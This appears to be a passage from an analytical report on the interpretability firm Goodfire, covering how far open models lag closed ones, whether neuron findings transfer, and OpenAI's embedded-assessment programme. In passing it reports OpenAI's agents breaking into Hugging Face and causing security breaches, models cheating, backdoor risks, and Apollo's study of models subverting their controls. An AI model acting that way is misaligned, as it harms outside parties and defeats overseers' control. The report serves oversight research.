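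Goodfire also has a commercial reason to work on these models, because many customers use them. According to Mozilla, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were Chinese open models in August. The risk of backdoors is partly a reason to use Goodfire's products, since someone with the weights can look for hidden behaviour. But a probe detects only what its makers trained it to detect, so a clean result doesn't show that a model is safe.

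The more immediate risk is that Chinese developers will have less to release. In November the administration issued rules restricting remote access to advanced US chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). US developers are also trying to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. Z.ai may delay GLM-5.5, which had been expected in November, until 2027, and the gap between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026). The US could therefore reduce Goodfire's supply of new models without banning any of them.

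### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Two estimates put the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. For one of them, the research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single index and converts the average gap of 8 points into months.

Mozilla used data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task a model can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla's analysis gives closed models a task length 1.74 times that of open ones, and closed models double their task length every 5.5 months. The lag is the time they took to grow by that factor:

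5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

If the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open one can handle a task of about 7 hours. The length of task that open models can handle has been doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. At that rate, open models would reach the closed models' present level in about three months, though closed models would also have improved by then.

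The gap shrinks when a strong open model comes out and grows until the next one, so an average can mislead about any particular month. On 1 September 2026, the gap was 5 points on Epoch's index, compared with the average of 8.

The gap also varies with the task. Kimi K3 ranked first in a test of building websites when it came out. But Anthropic's Fable 5 leads it by 92 Elo points on a test of professional knowledge work, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. When models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. Companies that want agents to work through long documents could find open models much further behind than four months suggests.

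Small differences between benchmark scores mean little. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, Mozilla lists Kimi K3 at 88.3 and the closed model Sol at 88.8, using figures that come mostly from developers. Meta's comparison puts K3 at 85 on the same test. K3's two scores differ by about 3 points, which is more than the half-point gap between K3 and Sol in Mozilla's list.

Both estimates also cover a period when Chinese developers often released strong models. If open models stopped improving for six months while closed models kept improving at the rate Mozilla measured, closed models' task length would grow from 1.74 times that of open models to about 3.7 times.

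## Closed frontier models and Goodfire's access to OpenAI

Goodfire can't download the most capable models, which are also the ones whose failures could do the most damage. The argument that it can't study them independently runs as follows:

1. The most capable models are closed.
2. Goodfire's methods need a model's internals.
3. Outsiders see a closed model's internals only if the developer agrees.

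If all this is true, Goodfire learns about the inside of a closed frontier model either indirectly, from work on open models, or with the developer's permission.

The best models are currently closed, and the best open ones are about four months behind. That estimate compares released models, but developers also have models that they use only internally, so the true lag is probably longer. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will have access to at least one of OpenAI's internal models, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For many questions a few months hardly matter, since researchers can study what happens inside an older model when it cheats. But if a behaviour first appears in the newest closed models, Goodfire cannot study it until an open model shows it too.

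Goodfire can do some monitoring with output probabilities alone, but its main methods need activations. A law could force closed developers to provide activations, but without one Goodfire has to ask those developers for access.

### Whether findings on open models carry over

Detailed findings about one model don't transfer to another. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that makes the model more likely to write "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking software John the Ripper and the other about who wrote a book of the Bible. Nobody can look up the same neuron in a closed model, because that model has different weights. A general finding, such as that most neurons have a function people can describe, is more likely to carry over.

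Goodfire made a claim of this kind in October 2026, when Cammarata estimated in an essay that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B have one main job. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. Another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He reports similar results to the Qwen estimate in models as large as Kimi K3, but describes the new audits as preliminary and the essay as a working hypothesis.

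In November, Tigges and colleagues published the companion paper, which reports measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. When the team switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations each time the model ran, its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

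The team also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron it studied. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also guess the neuron's activity word by word. When the team switched a neuron off and substituted these guesses for its activity, the guesses repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The descriptions could also be used to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

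These are good results, but some of the tests are fairly easy. Random text rarely mentions Colorado, so it is easy to tell apart from text that activates a Colorado neuron. An average loss can also hide rare failures. If the loss is normally 2 per token, a 2.9% rise is 0.058. That could be a tiny rise on every token or a rise of 5.8 on one token in a hundred, and dangerous behaviour may well occur in the rare cases.

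### Scale and unknown architectures

The paper's sparsity figures all come from one model, as *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out. In a similar test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose with size in the three other families that don't use a mixture-of-experts design, though only 1.4-fold in one of them.

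If this trend continues, a closed frontier model will use more neurons per token than the open models in these tests, even if each neuron is easy to describe. In Cammarata's audit, about 3% of neurons couldn't be explained. As a rough illustration, the same share of 286,000 neurons would leave researchers with around 8,600 unexplained neurons for every token.

inneratom-ai also found that some of the apparent tidiness may come from the experts. In two mixture-of-experts models, a standard clustering method that grouped the same tokens made the neurons look almost as selective as the model's own sorting did. The group hasn't run this check on the model Goodfire used, and thinks the result might be different there.

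Closed models could also have designs that nobody outside the company knows about. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong post, testingthewaters (2026) raises this objection but thinks at least some of Goodfire's work probably transfers. The post's larger concern is the texts Goodfire used, and whether the descriptions would still work on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, since people most need explanations in unfamiliar situations.

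Cammarata's own evidence strengthens the objection about architecture. He went back to InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model in which almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% were. If design changes can make neurons more readable, other changes could make them less so. However, he found similar results in models from Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which suggests that readability doesn't depend on one company's design.

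Shone and Dunlap provide some support from outside Goodfire. They looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output, and found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their example comes from Llama, and their companion study also used open models, so their work doesn't show whether closed models are as readable, even though it came from Anthropic's fellowship programme.

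### How much readable neurons would explain

Several researchers thought Cammarata's essay promised too much. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and thought it left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of a leading model's workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. These reactions appear in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

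Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said the news was not a full solution and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. He also promised technical results, which appeared three weeks later, so the critics hadn't yet seen them.

The November paper partly answers Potts because it replaces a hunch with measurements that others can check, and inneratom-ai has begun checking them. Hilton's objection is harder to answer. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Someone could describe nearly every neuron in a model and still not know how hundreds of thousands of them together produce a decision to cheat.

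Goodfire's public position on superposition, the packing of several concepts into one neuron, has also changed. An earlier interview with Eric Ho, Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, credits his team with untangling it. Cammarata now doubts that the concepts were tangled in the first place. Researchers misread InceptionV1 for years even though they had its weights, so their conclusions about closed models, whose weights they have never seen, deserve even more caution.

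### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its embedded assessments on 16 November 2026. It chose Goodfire, Transluce, Apollo Research and METR, and said assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These resources include checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with the staff responsible.

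Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI, where they will use its platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. They will mainly monitor and debug training runs and help with alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. The primary audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses, according to OpenAI's text, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

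Access to OpenAI's models could be more useful to Goodfire's research than another open model. If the access includes checkpoints and training data, Goodfire could trace how a behaviour develops in a frontier model, as it did with the open model Olmo. It could also test whether neurons in OpenAI's models are as readable as those in Qwen. That would answer the question about unknown architectures for one developer, and outsiders would learn the answer too if Goodfire could publish it.

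Working during training also lets Goodfire look for problems when they arise, provided that OpenAI gives it the relevant runs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development.

### Publication rights

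Apollo has negotiated explicit rights to report to the public. It will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. It will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess.

Under the pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The paper calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot.

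Transluce negotiated different terms. It takes no payment from OpenAI and has editorial control of its report, but it can't publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI decides whether to grant its requests for more access, and Transluce will publicly report which ones are refused. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Goodfire's terms may differ from both, so neither agreement shows whether OpenAI pays Goodfire or what Goodfire can publish. Apollo's reports should help the public judge OpenAI, while Goodfire's work is mainly meant to help OpenAI improve its models. Mowshowitz says Goodfire's part "seems a lot like" contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability.

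That description seems fair, and contract work can still make a model safer. A researcher who finds a fault during training and tells the engineers may do more good than one who publishes it months later. But outsiders can't count the arrangement as an independent check on OpenAI unless Goodfire is free to publish findings OpenAI dislikes.

### The dispute over employee-level access

In September, after the Hugging Face attack and a similar pledge by Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Many safety researchers think OpenAI's November programme falls far short of that promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

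Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow. She said that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots, but only two of the four groups really seem able to talk to them. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

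Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord but does not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He worries that the company is retreating from that pledge, but hopes the pilot will lead OpenAI to fulfil it.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

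Both sides could be right, since a team can have deep access to a few systems and no access to the rest. Activations and training data are probably more useful to Goodfire than Slack for debugging a training run, but Slack would be more useful for finding out which worrying runs OpenAI had left out of the assessment.

### The talks about buying Goodfire

OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its valuation in February. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times during the summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability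 Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable another way, according to Mowshowitz, who cites a summary of the reporting. Staying independent leaves it more potential customers, because OpenAI's rivals would be unlikely to let an OpenAI subsidiary examine their unreleased models, and companies that bring their own models to Silico might hesitate too.

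As part of OpenAI, Goodfire's researchers could have expected lasting access to frontier models. Because the company stayed independent, they need OpenAI's agreement for each project. But joining OpenAI might have meant losing the freedom to publish and to work on other companies' models. Goodfire wants to learn how models from many developers work, so refusing was a reasonable choice, though it would look less reasonable if no other closed developer gave Goodfire access.

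Goodfire isn't fully neutral between developers, because Anthropic has been an investor since 2025. An OpenAI executive might reasonably worry about showing unreleased models to a company that a competitor partly owns. So far, the investment hasn't stopped OpenAI from giving Goodfire access. The programme has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, and the assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, which should make leaks less likely.

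### Developers that build their own tools

Closed developers can also do this work without Goodfire. Google DeepMind has built activation probes, one of the products Goodfire sells, for its closed model Gemini. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that DeepMind's interpretability team has moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to practical safety problems on which it can measure progress. The shift puts the team in more direct competition with Goodfire's monitors. Anthropic's researchers already audit Claude's activations before release.

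A large developer's in-house team has access to every checkpoint without negotiating for it, and can use whatever Goodfire publishes. A probe is cheap to train once someone has worked out which examples to use, so the developer has little reason to keep paying for one.

Goodfire has to offer such developers something their own teams lack. It might have better methods or more experience with different models. OpenAI was doing interpretability research by 2023, yet its leaders still considered spending billions on Goodfire, which suggests that Goodfire does have something of value. An outside company can also offer independent judgement, which an in-house team cannot, but that is of limited use when the main audience is the developer's own staff.
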